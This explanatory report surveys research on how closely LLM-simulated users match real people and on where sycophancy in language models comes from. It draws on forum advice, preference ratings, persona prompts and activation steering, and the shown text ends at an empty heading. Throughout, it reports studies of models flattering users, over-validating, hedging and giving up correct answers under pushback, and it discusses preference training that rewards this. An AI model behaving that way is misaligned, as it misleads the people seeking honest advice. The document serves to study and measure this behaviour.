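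Those rates cover every message, including those that didn't follow a mistake, so they measure reactions to mistakes only loosely. Some simulators also came close to people on this score, including GPT-5.1, which scored 88.1. GPT-4o could overact as well as underreact. When it played a customer with a missing order number, it complained of being "cursed with bad luck".

Most of the general-purpose simulators made the agent look better than it was. It succeeded in 63.6% of conversations with people and in up to 77.8% with simulated customers. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) tested τ-bench's shopping tasks with people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. Compared with these people, simulated users made the agent look more successful on moderately difficult tasks but less successful on hard ones. Using a different model to play the user changed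 the success rate by up to 9 percentage points. The simulated users were also poorer stand-ins for speakers of Indian English and African American Vernacular English.

GPT-5.1 overrated how human-like the agent seemed by an average of 55% of the scale, which is more than a full step on a survey that offered only "no", "partially" and "yes". It overrated the agent's overall performance by 18% of the scale, or about 0.7 points on a scale from 1 to 5. But it was slightly stricter than people about whether the agent had completed the task. The participants had been through the conversation themselves, while the model judged it from a transcript, which may explain some of the difference.

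Real users also often disagree with the result when an automatic check is used in place of a simulated user's opinion. τ-bench passes an agent if the database ends up in the expected state. Participants considered the task a success in 70.6% of the conversations that failed this check, and a failure or only a partial success in 33% of those that passed.

### Adding friction with a persona

Zhou and colleagues tried to make GPT-5-mini act as a more difficult user on 50 tasks. Their persona prompt, based on their own findings, told it to reveal information gradually, express uncertainty, push back, and show frustration after errors. Polite wording fell from 44% of messages to 28%, closer to the 11% among people on those tasks. Expressions of uncertainty rose from 7% to 13%, further from the 6% among people. Emotional language fell from 1.3%, the same rate as among people, to 0.7%, despite the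 instruction to show frustration. The index dropped from 70.9 to 64.6. Describing human behaviors in the prompt was not enough here, though a test of one prompt on one model can't show that prompting never works.

*Beyond Cooperative Simulators* (2026) replaces the hand-written prompt with an automated search. The search starts with a small program that writes personas, and improves it in a loop:

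1. A language model reads a task and a list of traits, initially terse, sceptical, frustrated and ambiguous. It proposes a varied group of characters, with each trait switched on or off.
2. The model expands each character into a page of role-play instructions. These may change how the customer talks but not what the customer wants or knows.
3. A simulated customer with each persona has a full conversation with the agent.
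4. The program reduces the customer's side to 19 measurements, which closely follow the four behavioural measures in the User-Sim Index. A classifier trained on real and default simulated customers estimates how likely it is that a human wrote the messages. A second score, coverage, rewards a group of personas for spreading across the range of real customers.
5. A language model criticises the best and worst conversations, and another edits the program. The search repeats this for up to 70 rounds and keeps the version that does best on tasks set aside for the purpose.

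A classifier is easy to fool, so the coverage score is included to keep the search from settling on one odd style that the classifier mistakes for human.

A Qwen model played the customer in shopping tasks from τ²-bench, a newer version of the benchmark. The classifier gave the default simulator an average probability of 0.11 of being human, compared with 0.29 for personas that a model wrote in one attempt, 0.78 for the evolved personas, and 0.95 for real customers. When the researchers started the search with only cooperative traits, such as politeness and patience, it still produced difficult customers, so the difficult behaviour came from the human data, not the starting list.

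Sixteen participants judged the results of the search, which had relied on the classifier. They read conversations without knowing whether the customer was real or simulated, and labelled the evolved personas human 80.4% of the time, real customers 80.0% and the default simulator 46.5%. The classifier's estimates correlated with these judgements at 0.49, so it was a useful but rough substitute for human judges.

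Message length accounted for about two thirds of the weight in the classifier, which measured the share of very short messages, the average length and the variation in length. The default simulator wrote 55 words per message, while people wrote 9 and the evolved personas wrote 11. The default simulator also used emotional language in about 10% of messages, compared with under 1% for people. Real customers in these tasks were mostly brief and slow to volunteer details, and only occasionally angry. Making a simulated customer furious for the sake of realism may therefore make it less like real customers.

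### Meeting real people

A simulated user can seem human in a transcript and still be of no use to a developer, so a harder test is to train assistants with different simulated users and then let people try them. Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, did this with copies of one small model, Qwen2.5-3B. One copy practised with a larger model instructed to role-play a user. Another practised with a version of that larger model that the researchers had trained further on real users' messages from WildChat, a collection of conversations with ChatGPT. Everything else stayed the same, including the models that scored the conversations.

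The researchers then asked 283 people to write something, such as a blog post or a personal statement, with two assistants side by side, choosing the better reply at each of at least five turns:

| Comparison | Win rate of the first | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Trained with role-played users vs untrained | 50.6% | 46.5–54.9% |
| Trained with users learned from human data vs untrained | 58.1% | 54.3–61.8% |
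| Human data vs role-play | 57.3% | 53.4–61.1% |

The assistant's scores rose during training with the role-played user, but the training produced no detectable benefit for people. The assistant apparently learned to please that particular role-played user.

Adding personas such as "Be Impatient" to the role-played user helped in automated tests, but the researchers did not try that version with people. On WildBench, a benchmark in which other models grade replies to real users' requests, the assistant trained with personas beat the untrained one 61.3% of the time. The win rate was 55.4% for the assistant trained with plain role-play and 68.4% for the one trained with the simulator that had learned from human data. Using a larger model improved simulators trained on human data but did not make role-played users more useful for training.

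But training on human data doesn't guarantee a good score on the User-Sim Index. UserLM-8B, another simulator trained on WildChat, scored only 62.0 and sometimes introduced itself as the customer-service agent. Its training on casual chats may not have prepared it to follow the test's detailed airline and shopping instructions.

*Beyond Cooperative Simulators* also includes a trial with people. The researchers trained one agent on conversations with default simulated customers and another on a mixture that included the evolved personas. In 239 live chats, 36 participants completed 36.4% of tasks with the second agent and 29.5% with the first. The paper reports this as a 23% relative improvement, but the difference is only 7 percentage points, which could easily be chance with so few chats. Unwanted actions fell from 18.6% to 10.2%, which is more encouraging but also uncertain.

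Neither study measured success by simulated users' opinions. Suh and colleagues' rewards came from separate judging models, and the evolved personas had to look human, but their ratings didn't have to match anyone's. The studies support using more realistic conversation partners, but they give no reason to trust those partners' opinions of the service.

### Objecting at the right moments

A simulated user can complain as often as people do and still complain about the wrong things. Huang (2026), in *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?*, took WildChat conversations in which the assistant clearly disagreed or agreed with something the user had said. Simulators then wrote the next message, and Huang compared it with what the real user had written. Real users who replied pushed back after 20.5% of disagreements and 8.2% of agreements. The main simulator, OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna, pushed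 back 27.1% of the time in both cases. Its objections depended much more on whether the assistant was right:

| What the assistant did | Real users pushed back | GPT-6 Luna pushed back |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreed with the user, correctly | 19% | 21% |
| Disagreed with the user, incorrectly | 24% | 49% |
| Agreed with the user, correctly | 7% | 16% |
| Agreed with the user, incorrectly | 12% | 58% |

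The last row is the strangest. In one conversation, a user had argued that nothing can ever fall into a black hole, and the assistant partly agreed. The real user then repeated the argument, but Luna, playing that user, explained why it was wrong. Luna responded like an expert checking facts, although its role was to defend the user's opinion. This could mislead tests of sycophancy that check whether an assistant gives in when a simulated user disputes a correct answer. Language models labelled the reactions and judged who was correct, so the exact rates are uncertain.

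Showing Luna examples of real replies from similar situations lowered its overall pushback rate to about 24%. But it still objected equally often after agreement and disagreement, so it had learned how users talk but not when they object. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 responded to disagreement much more like people do, though they pushed back about twice as often as people after being contradicted. These newer simulators are no longer too agreeable in general, and some are harder to please than real users.

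The decision to walk away is even harder to reproduce. The participants in τ-bench had an assigned goal and could not really lose interest. *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (Chen, 2026) used 2,790 real conversations between an AI sales agent and parents considering a Chinese matchmaking service, 793 of which ended in a payment. A simulator wrote the parent's next message at several points in a sample of these conversations, and a model rated the real and simulated messages from 0 (resisting) to 4 (deciding to buy).

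Simulated parents were keener than the real parents they were based on, by 0.40 steps for parents who never paid but only 0.09 steps for those who later did. Where a real parent wrote "Busy", the simulated one asked about the price. After a sales pitch, 75% of simulated replies showed the parent considering the purchase, compared with 45% of real ones, so an agent trained on the simulation would learn that pitching works far better than it does.

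Chen then told the simulator that it could be uninterested or impatient. The average error almost disappeared, but non-buyers were still 0.10 steps too keen and buyers were now 0.19 steps too reluctant. Chen concludes that the instruction moved the error from one group to the other.

Some of that remaining error may be unavoidable. Suppose two parents have similar backgrounds and have sent the same messages so far, but one has privately decided not to pay. The simulator can't tell them apart, so on average it will be too keen for the parent who has decided not to pay and too reluctant for the other. Even a simulator that perfectly reproduced the mix of replies from such parents would show this pattern when the conversations were sorted by who eventually paid. The instruction may therefore have achieved much of the improvement a persona can bring across a population, without making individual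 decisions predictable.

Simulators that learn from people may do better than prompted ones when the service is bad. In *ConvApparel* (Meshi, Balog and colleagues, 2026), people shopped for clothes with good and deliberately bad AI recommenders and reported their own satisfaction. Simulators built from these conversations adapted more realistically to an unfamiliar recommender than a prompted one did, though none fully matched people.

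A high realism score does not rule out bad judgement. In *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026) gave simulated users ten faults, such as approving broken work, favouring one agent or pursuing the wrong goal. They checked whether existing measures gave the faulty versions lower scores. An index adapted from the behavioural part of the User-Sim Index detected none of the ten faults. Three other sets of measures detected five or six, and none detected the favouritism. The researchers' own set detected all ten, but the researchers had also designed the faults.

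Comparison with people is therefore the safest check, and it can be small. The User-Sim Index paper recommends using simulators for broad comparisons between agents, then having people repeat a smaller set of easy and hard tasks to see whether the same agent still performs best.

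## What faults do models inherit from human advice?

Comparing a model with people shows how well it imitates them, but people sometimes give bad advice, and a model that learns from that advice can pick up the same faults. Later training can add other faults, because the people who rate the model's replies have their own preferences.

Researchers often study this with public forums, where anyone can read the question, the answers and the votes. One favourite is r/AmItheAsshole, a section of the website Reddit where people describe a conflict and ask whether they behaved badly. Commenters answer with one of five labels:

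| Label | Stands for | Who is at fault |
|---|---|---|
| YTA | You're the Asshole | The poster |
| NTA | Not the Asshole | The other person |
| ESH | Everyone Sucks Here | Both |
| NAH | No Assholes Here | Neither |
| INFO | More information needed | Undecided |

### How forum advice reaches a model

Pretraining text often includes Reddit threads, and in 2024 Reddit announced agreements that let Google and OpenAI use its data. But developers of commercial models rarely publish how much forum text they use, and researchers can seldom trace bad advice to a particular thread. So when people claim that a model got a fault from Reddit, they are usually inferring it from a resemblance between the model's advice and Reddit posts.

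*A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021) describes another direct use of forum data, this time at Anthropic. The researchers trained preference models, which score replies by how much people would like them. Developers can use these scores to train an assistant. Because human ratings are expensive, the researchers first trained the models on millions of pairs of texts from Reddit, Stack Exchange and Wikipedia, with one text in each pair marked as better. This helped the models learn from much smaller sets of ratings, even on unrelated subjects.

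Forum data can therefore teach a model which replies to rate highly, as well as what people write. Training worked better, though, when the researchers replaced each ranked comparison with separate "good" and "bad" labels. The gain was about 5 percentage points when they then trained the models on only 500 pairs of ratings. They suspect that models trained on the rankings later had to unlearn part of them. The experiment is five years old and doesn't show that developers train current assistants this way.

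### The weaknesses of forum advice

Commenters hear only one side of a dispute. Suppose Mara shouts at her sister Ruth for calling the cereal café childish, then asks r/AmItheAsshole who was wrong. Her post may leave out that she had just asked Ruth for $10,000. *Moral Judgments in Online Discourse are not Biased by Gender* (Betti, Bajardi and De Francisci Morales, 2024) analysed 33,421 posts that gave the poster's age and gender. Commenters blamed the poster in only 22% of them. The verdicts alone can't show whether most posters behaved well or told their stories favourably.

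Posters are not representative of the public either. Women wrote 65% of these posts, and nearly half of the posters were between 19 and 26. Commenters are also self-selected, since they choose which threads to answer, but the study describes only the posters.

Votes may reward certainty. According to *Recognition Without Authorization* (van Nuenen, 2026), voting on another forum, r/relationship_advice, favours firm moral judgements and hides ambivalence. The top comments there are blunter than the model replies in the study, but the study doesn't compare popular and unpopular comments on the same posts, which would be necessary to show that votes favour certainty.

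There is better evidence that commenters apply fixed templates to certain conflicts. Van Nuenen selected 153 posts on which at least 70% of the longer, upvoted comments used the language of leaving a partner. Controlling behaviour was the subject of 28% of these posts but only 8% of all posts. Family conflict, emotional dependency and cultural differences were less than half as common as in all posts. Van Nuenen concludes that commenters are most certain when a story fits a familiar script, which is not necessarily when the situation is most serious. But selecting posts by how many comments mention leaving would produce the same pattern if leaving is better advice for someone with a controlling partner than for someone with a difficult mother-in-law.

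The advice to leave also assumes that the person has money and somewhere to go, as van Nuenen points out. It rests on cultural assumptions too. In *ELEPHANT*, a test of sycophancy in advice, Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2026) warn that Reddit's verdicts reflect Western and American norms.

Forum advisers may also never learn whether their advice worked. People vote on a comment soon after reading it, but the consequences of leaving a marriage or cutting off a sister can take years to appear. Van Nuenen's data cover four months of posts, comments and votes but do not record what the posters did next. A model trained on such threads learns which advice people liked but gets little information about which advice helped. This is a reason to expect a fault, but researchers would have to follow the posters to find out whether popular advice turned out badly.

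### Do commenters judge men more harshly?

In the posts that Betti and colleagues studied, the odds of a negative verdict were 2.21 times as high for men as for women. That works out at about 31% of men's posts and 17% of women's. Commenters might be biased against men, or men might be more willing to post about bad behaviour.

To separate these explanations, the researchers looked for pairs of similar stories, one by a man and one by a woman. They used embeddings to measure how close two stories were in meaning. A second model estimated from the text how likely the author was to be male. While training it, the researchers randomly swapped words such as "wife" and "husband" so that it couldn't rely on them. The two stories in a pair had to be close on both measures and on the same topic, with authors no more than five years apart in age. The effect of gender is then the average difference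 in verdicts:

effect = (1/N) Σ [Y(man) − Y(woman)]

N is the number of pairs, and Y is 1 if commenters blamed the author and 0 if they didn't. If commenters blamed the man in 30 of 100 pairs and the woman in 25, the effect would be 0.05, or 5 percentage points.

With the strictest matching, the researchers found no significant difference. Looser matching gave 699 pairs, in which commenters blamed men 6 percentage points more often (95% interval 2 to 10). Human raters read 100 of these pairs and judged 63 similar. The gap was 3 points in the similar pairs, which could easily be chance, and 30 points in the others. Most of the remaining gap therefore seems to come from poor matches. "Friendship and relationships" was the only recognisable topic with a significant gap against men.

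The paper's title overstates this evidence. The interval for the similar pairs runs from −10 to 16 points, so a substantial bias is still possible, and the 699 pairs cover only 6% of men's posts. But the study shows that much of the raw gap comes from differences in what men and women post about.

A model could learn an unfair bias even from fair verdicts. If men post about worse behaviour than women do, a model may learn to associate the word "girlfriend" with blame, and then blame a man who did nothing wrong. *Social Sycophancy* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025), the first version of the ELEPHANT paper, reports a pattern that fits this. Among posters whom the forum had blamed, models were more likely than average to agree with the forum if the post mentioned a wife or girlfriend, and more likely to clear the poster if it mentioned a husband or boyfriend. The final version reports that people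 also side more with posters who mention a boyfriend, and suggests that some models learned this bias in pretraining and exaggerated it. Neither version matched posts with similar stories, so some of the difference could still come from what the posters had done.

### How much more agreeable are models than people?

ELEPHANT measures what Cheng and colleagues call social sycophancy, or protecting a user's self-image too much. A model can do this by reassuring the user (validation), hedging instead of giving clear guidance (indirectness), or accepting a doubtful assumption in the user's question (framing). GPT-4o labelled whether each reply showed each behaviour, and it agreed with the majority of three human annotators at least 83% of the time.

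A model's score for a behaviour is its average difference from people on the same questions:

S = (1/n) Σ [s(model) − s(human)]

Each s is 1 if the reply shows the behaviour and 0 if it doesn't, and n is the number of questions. A model that validates the user in 70 of 100 replies, where people did so in 20, scores 0.50. These are the averages for 11 models:

| Behaviour | People, general advice | Models, general advice | Gap when the forum blamed the poster |
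|---|---|---|---|
| Validation | 22% | 72% | 50 points |
| Indirectness | 21% | 84% | 57 points |
| Accepting the framing | 60% | 88% | 34 points |

The 3,027 general questions came with human answers from earlier studies of advice. The last column uses 2,000 posts from r/AmItheAsshole, with the top-voted comment as the human answer. Those comments are bound to be harsh, since the researchers chose posts whose authors the forum had condemned. But the gaps are about as large for the general questions, which they didn't choose that way.

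The models date from 2025 or earlier. Gemini 1.5 Flash was the main exception, because it validated blamed posters about as often as people did and accepted their framing less often. GPT-5 was more direct than most, but its validation score was still 0.44 on general questions. A high score is not always a fault, since a grieving person may need reassurance more than instructions.

ELEPHANT also tests whether a model sides with whichever party describes the conflict. The researchers took 1,591 conflicts in which the forum had cleared the poster and had GPT-4o rewrite each from the other person's point of view. Models that could answer only YTA or NTA cleared both narrators in 48% of cases on average. The rate was 15% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini, 22% for GPT-5 and 68% for Llama-8B. *Measuring Moral Sycophancy Is Harder Than It Looks* (Wang, 2026) reports less of this behaviour in DeepSeek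 R1, which reasons before it answers.

This test has a weakness, because the forum never judged the rewritten stories. In one original post, a man got angry at his mother-in-law for screaming at his wife until his wife took their baby out of its car seat on the highway. The rewritten version opens with a grandmother who yelled at her son-in-law for doing nothing to calm a crying baby. A careful reader might find neither narrator at fault, because each account leaves out or softens different facts. The 48% therefore reflects both flattery and the ordinary problem of hearing only one side.

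*Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) uses these posts to compare models' replies in chat interfaces with their replies through programming interfaces. As its title indicates, sycophancy differs between the two, so ELEPHANT's rates, which come mostly from programming interfaces, may not match what people see in a chat window.

### Raters who prefer agreeable answers

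Models validate and hedge more than they would if they simply copied blunt forum comments. The usual explanation is post-training, in which people compare replies and the model learns to produce the kind they prefer.

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma et al., 2023) gave early evidence that models learn sycophancy from human preferences. Assistants praised a text more when the user claimed to like it, and often gave up correct answers when the user challenged them. In ratings collected by Anthropic, people were more likely to prefer replies that matched the user's views. People and preference models both sometimes chose a convincing, flattering reply over a correct one.

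Cheng and colleagues later looked for social sycophancy in four sets of ratings. They compared the winning and losing replies to 1,445 requests for advice in three of the sets, and 10,000 pairs of replies from HH-RLHF, which Anthropic collected to train helpful and harmless assistants:

| Behaviour | Advice: winning replies | Advice: losing replies | HH-RLHF: winning replies | HH-RLHF: losing replies |
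|---|---|---|---|---|
| Validation | 38% | 33% | 5% | 4% |
| Indirectness | 58% | 54% | 47% | 41% |
| Accepting the framing | 18% | 19% | 55% | 55% |

The differences for validation and indirectness are statistically significant but small, though training can magnify a small preference. If raters choose the more reassuring of two otherwise equal replies 55% of the time, a preference model that learns this will score the reassuring reply slightly higher each time. An assistant trained to maximise that score may end up reassuring nearly everyone.

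These comparisons can't show that raters chose the replies because they were reassuring, since winning replies may have been better in other ways. In one of the sets, UltraFeedback, an AI model rated the replies instead of people.

Cheng and colleagues found stronger evidence that preferences control some of these behaviours by training copies of Llama-8B on pairs of replies. They marked the validating reply as better only where the human adviser had also been validating. The model's validation score on general questions fell from 0.59 to −0.12, slightly below the human level. The same method cut indirectness from 0.73 to −0.04. However, a version trained to question the user's framing did no better than before, scoring 0.32 after training compared with 0.30 before. This suggests that changing a model's tone is easier than making it notice a bad assumption.

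### Can a forum verdict serve as the correct answer?

When a model clears someone whom the forum blamed, either the model or the forum could be wrong. A model can also get a low sycophancy score just by being harsh. The first ELEPHANT paper tested eight models on equal numbers of posters whom the forum had blamed and cleared. Gemini cleared only 18% of the blamed posters, compared with 52% for GPT-4o, but it also blamed 47% of the cleared posters, compared with 5% for GPT-4o. Overall, GPT-4o agreed with the forum slightly more often than Gemini did.

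A model's verdict also depends heavily on how researchers ask for it. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, gave four models 2,939 posts from early 2025, then changed the wording of each story or the instructions. They tried to keep the conflict itself the same:

| What the researchers changed | Verdicts that changed |
|---|---|
| Nothing (asked again) | 8.3% |
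| A minor detail or sentence | 7.5% |
| A sentence that blames or defends the poster | 10.8% |
| The narration (plain first or third person) | 24.3% |
| The order (explanation before verdict) | 22.8% |
| The instructions (removed completely) | 55.0% |

The last change matters most for advice, because people rarely ask a chatbot for a formal verdict. In a sample balanced across types of verdict, the models blamed the poster in 38.2% of cases when they had to choose a label first. When they were given only the story, they blamed the poster in 9.2% of cases and usually offered support and practical suggestions. Another model converted these free replies into labels, which is imprecise. Two people who labeled replies the same way chose the same label only 66% of the time, although they agreed 89% of the time on whether the reply blamed the poster.

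Flattery doesn't explain all of this instability. In one post, a man had questioned his girlfriend's decision to drink tea with caffeine, which makes her anxious. When the researchers replaced his closing question with "I don't think I did anything wrong here", three of the four models switched from blaming nobody to blaming him. A model that just agreed with users would have accepted that he had done nothing wrong.

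The boundaries between the forum's labels are also unclear. Across the changes to the stories, models reversed 54% of their "no one at fault" verdicts and 51% of their "everyone at fault" verdicts, but only 9% of those that blamed the other person. ELEPHANT's two-sided test allows only YTA and NTA, so it excludes the middle answers that would suit many of these cases. Human commenters may be no more consistent than the models, but Van Nuenen and Sachdeva didn't test this.

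A forum verdict is best treated as a record of how one community reacted to one telling of a story. It can show whether a model matches that community, which is the population sense of "realistic". It is a weak standard for the correct answer, and results based on it may not carry over to other settings. Cheng and colleagues repeated the two-sided test with disputes about etiquette from 75 countries. DeepSeek-V3 sided with both people in 65% of the Reddit conflicts but 11% of the etiquette disputes, while Gemini's rate rose from 15% to 49%.

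### Copied faults and added faults

Comparing models' answers with human ones helps separate the faults that models copied from those that post-training added. Models validated and hedged far more often than people did, which copying the average adviser can't explain. The ratings and the Llama-8B experiment both suggest that post-training was the cause. But models could already copy flattery from human writing. Moskvoretskii and colleagues found a pattern of activity for sycophancy very early in pretraining, so post-training probably turned an occasional human habit into the model's usual manner.

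It is harder to tell why models accept the user's framing. People often did it too, so models may have learned it from them and then exaggerated it. But raters showed no preference for it, and retraining on preferences barely changed it.

Templates and cultural assumptions are more likely to be copied, because forum advice contains them before any rater sees a model's reply. The evidence that models have absorbed them is mostly indirect. The gendered pattern in verdicts is the closest thing to a documented case. A cleaner test would compare base models with the assistants built from them on the same posts, but ELEPHANT tested only finished assistants.

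The two kinds of fault can also hide each other. If Mara asks about Ruth, a gentle assistant may suggest an honest conversation even though it has learned the forum's habit of telling people to cut off difficult relatives. Asking it to answer like a forum commenter might remove the excessive gentleness but bring out that habit.

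## Does a human persona make advice more candid?

Van Nuenen tested this by asking models to answer relationship questions as a forum commenter would. One post shows what such a persona might add. A man who had saved for eight years while living with his parents resented that the cost of a house would fall on him because his girlfriend earned less, and he wondered whether to break up with her. The top comment told him to do it, because he sounded selfish and she deserved someone better. A language model thanked him for sharing his feelings and gave him a numbered list of things to reflect on.

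The comment is more candid. It may be wrong, but it contains a criticism that the man could consider, and the model's reply doesn't.

### How models answer without a persona

Van Nuenen first gave four models 11,565 posts from r/relationship_advice, without titles or instructions. The models were mostly small, and van Nuenen chose them for their low cost, so the companies' best models might behave differently. The human answer to each post was the highest-voted comment that had a score of at least 5 and was at least 200 characters long.

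The measures count words and phrases from fixed lists. The leave ratio is

leave ratio = L / (L + S)

L is the number of words such as "leave", "divorce" and "dump", and S is the number of words such as "stay", "communicate" and "forgive". A reply with three leave words and one stay word scores 0.75. The certainty ratio compares words like "definitely" with words like "might" in the same way. The permission measure compares phrases that allow someone to act, such as "you can leave", with phrases that only offer support, such as "you deserve better" or "that sounds really hard".

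| Measure | Top comments | DeepSeek v3.2 | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | GPT-4.1-nano | Ministral 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave ratio, all posts | 0.58 | 0.40 | 0.37 | 0.22 | 0.20 |
| Leave ratio, 153 posts where the forum largely agreed | 0.87 | 0.56 | 0.57 | 0.37 | 0.34 |
| Certainty ratio | 0.42 | 0.28 | 0.26 | 0.15 | 0.16 |
| Therapy words per 1,000 tokens | 2.4 | 4.7 | 4.8 | 11.0 | 9.5 |
| Permission phrases for each supportive phrase | 5 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

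Counting words is a crude measure, since it treats "He refuses to communicate" as advice to stay. As a check, two people compared 50 pairs of human and model replies. In the 20 pairs where both saw a clear difference in how strongly the replies favoured leaving, they always agreed on which reply favoured it more. So the word lists are probably good enough for averages over thousands of posts, but not for judging a single reply.

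Van Nuenen argues that there is a limit to how directive the models will be, however clear the situation is. The 153 posts support this only in part. The models' leave ratios rose by 0.14 to 0.20 on those posts, so the models responded to what was in them. People's ratio rose by 0.29, but it was bound to be high because van Nuenen selected the posts by how many comments used the language of leaving.

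Better evidence comes from 891 posts about harmful situations. When van Nuenen asked the four models only to name each post's topic, all four put these posts in a harmful category, such as controlling behaviour. Yet the models' average leave ratio on them was 0.39, compared with 0.64 for people. Since the models had labelled the posts as harmful, a failure to detect the harm can't explain the gap. In one case, a woman's husband monitored her phone and timed her trips to the grocery store. The top commenter called this controlling, told her that she didn't need his permission to live her life, and advised her to plan her exit. GPT-4.1-nano called her frustration understandable and suggested couples counselling and a conversation about boundaries.

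### What the forum persona changed

Van Nuenen then told the models to respond to 500 of the posts as a commenter on r/relationship_advice would. The gap between models and people shrank by 48% for hedging and by 38% for recommendations to leave, but grew by 77% for permission to act. Van Nuenen gives only these percentages. Across all the posts, the models' average leave ratio was 0.30, which was 0.28 below the human average. If the gap without the persona was the same on these 500 posts, the persona raised the models' ratio to about 0.40.

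The effect also depended on the model. One poster had waited six years for a girlfriend to commit. With the persona, DeepSeek wrote "DUMP HER" and said that six years was far too long. GPT-4.1-nano, given the same persona, wrote "I totally get where you're coming from" and praised the poster's patience.

With a human persona, GPT-4.1-nano sounded like someone chatting online, whereas without one it tended to open like a counsellor, thanking people for their honest and detailed stories. But its reply with the persona still hedged on whether the poster should keep waiting, which was what the poster needed to know. DeepSeek changed both its tone and its advice, and only its reply took a position. A user who judged the two replies by how human they sounded might find both convincing.

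DeepSeek's reply also shows a weakness in the permission measure. "DUMP HER" adds to the count of leave words, but it matches none of the listed permission phrases because it is an order. A persona that gives more orders and more casual sympathy could seem to give less permission even when it is clear about what to do. Van Nuenen takes the wider gap as a sign that post-training suppresses permission to act especially strongly, but the word lists can't distinguish that explanation from a change in phrasing.

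More importantly for Mara, telling a user to leave a partner criticises the partner, who isn't in the conversation, and may even be what the user hoped to hear. Calling the man with the savings selfish took more candour, because he was the one asking. The leave ratio doesn't distinguish between these two kinds of criticism. The forum persona made models more directive, but van Nuenen didn't measure whether it made them more willing to criticise the person asking.

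### Agreeable and doubting characters

Mara could also ask for a persona other than a forum commenter, such as a tough investor or a kind aunt. Shah, Mishra and Silpasuwanchai (2026), in *Too Nice to Tell the Truth*, wrote 275 characters, ranging from confrontational critics to accommodating mediators, and had 13 small open models play them. Each model rated every character's agreeableness using 40 statements from a personality questionnaire. It then answered 4,950 messages in character. In each message, the user gave an opinion and asked for agreement with words like "Don't you agree?" A program used keywords to score each reply 1 for agreement, 0.5 for partial agreement or 0 for disagreement.

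In nine of the 13 models, more agreeable characters agreed with users more often, with correlations from 0.22 to 0.87. In the same nine models, the average character agreed less than the default assistant did. These are some of the results:

| Model | Default assistant's agreement | Average character's agreement | Correlation with agreeableness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 36% | 5% | 0.87 |
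| OLMo 3 7B | 12% | 6% | 0.85 |
| Mistral 7B | 46% | 29% | 0.57 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 40% | 32% | 0.40 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 39% | 40% | −0.48 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 37% | 59% | −0.20 |

A persona's personality matters in most of these models, but so does having a persona at all. In Llama, 99.3% of the characters agreed with users less than the default assistant did, including nearly all the kind ones. Shah and colleagues suggest that a detailed character gives the model something besides the user's opinion to base its responses on.

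Less agreement doesn't necessarily mean better judgement, though. A score of 5% means that Llama's characters flatly disagreed with at least 90% of the opinions. These covered ethics, politics and personal choices, and no sensible person would reject that many. Either the characters were contrary or the program misclassified replies written in character. The study also didn't test any large commercial models, and its largest model, GPT-OSS 20B, showed the opposite pattern.

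Researchers can also produce a doubting character without a prompt. Kelkar, Kakaria and colleagues (2026), in *Playing Devil's Advocate*, used the role recordings from the assistant axis research to push two models towards particular roles as they answered:

h′ = h + αv

Here h is the activity at one middle layer of the network, v is the direction from the default assistant to a role such as "skeptic", and α sets how strongly to push h in that direction. The test used 300 philosophy questions. In each, the user stated an opinion, and the model chose between two answers, one of which matched that opinion. The researchers measured sycophancy as the log probability of the matching answer minus that of the other.

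The roles were compared with a direction built specifically to control sycophancy, using about 2,000 labelled pairs of answers. On average, pushing the models towards the skeptic, judge and devil's advocate achieved 68% of that direction's effect in Gemma 2 27B and 98% in Qwen 3 32B. Pushing Gemma towards the skeptic lowered its rate of choosing the sycophantic answer by 9.6 percentage points, from about 60%.

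A role's name doesn't reliably predict its effect. Pushing Gemma towards "scientist" and "contrarian" reduced agreement, but Qwen agreed less when pushed away from them. Pushing Qwen in random directions also reduced agreement on average, so some of the effect in Qwen may have come from disturbing the model rather than making it sceptical. Roles such as "peacekeeper" didn't reliably make either model more agreeable.

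One example shows a change of tone without a change of position. The user wrote as the philosopher John Locke and argued that all knowledge comes from experience. Gemma normally replied that it was an honour to talk to him and largely took his side. When pushed towards the skeptic, it wrote "I must respectfully disagree". But when it had to choose between two answers, it chose the same one as it did without the push.

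### An adviser or a friend

In *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence*, Kelley and Riedl (2026) report that models maintain their positions better as advisers than as peers. But they assumed that a model acts as an adviser when someone asks it a personal question and as a peer when someone debates with it, rather than setting these roles with persona prompts.

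They varied what the model knew about the user. Nine models answered each question with and without a short profile covering the user's age, education, personality and other traits. A further model, GPT-4o-mini, then compared the two replies. This table gives how often the reply written with the profile scored higher, so 50% means that the profile made no difference:

| Task | Validation | Hedging | Accepting the user's framing | Openness to the user's position |
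|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal advice | 65.8% | 70.0% | 26.8% | not measured |
| Posts from r/AmItheAsshole | 63.8% | 68.3% | 50.9% | not measured |
| Debate | not measured | not measured | not measured | 70.4% |

Models given a profile were gentler in both kinds of advice. When they answered personal questions, they were also much more likely to challenge how the user saw the problem. For example, if Mara asks how to win Ruth's support for the café, a model told that Mara is impulsive might suggest that Ruth has a point. In the debates, the model first defended a position, and the user then strongly agreed or disagreed without giving an argument. A profile made the model more open to the user's side.

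The table also shows that Kelley and Riedl used different measures for advice and debate. The contrast is therefore weak evidence about roles, because it could come from the measures or the tasks. To test the effect of roles, they would need to put the same question to a model acting as an adviser and to one acting as a friend. A model can also challenge Mara's framing without being candid about the café, for instance by saying that her real problem is stress.

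Personal details had a clearer effect when used in arguments. In ten-round debates between two copies of Qwen 3, a profile alone didn't make the model change sides significantly more often, but the model did change sides more often when its opponent argued from personal experience. If Mara responds to each criticism with a story about how much the café means to her, the model may drop objections she hasn't answered.

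In Northeastern Global News' *How can you avoid AI sycophancy?*, the two researchers recommend keeping conversations with chatbots professional. They also say the models often expressed disagreement with apologies and corporate language that could be mistaken for agreement. Mara might therefore miss a model's criticism.

### What a warm manner costs

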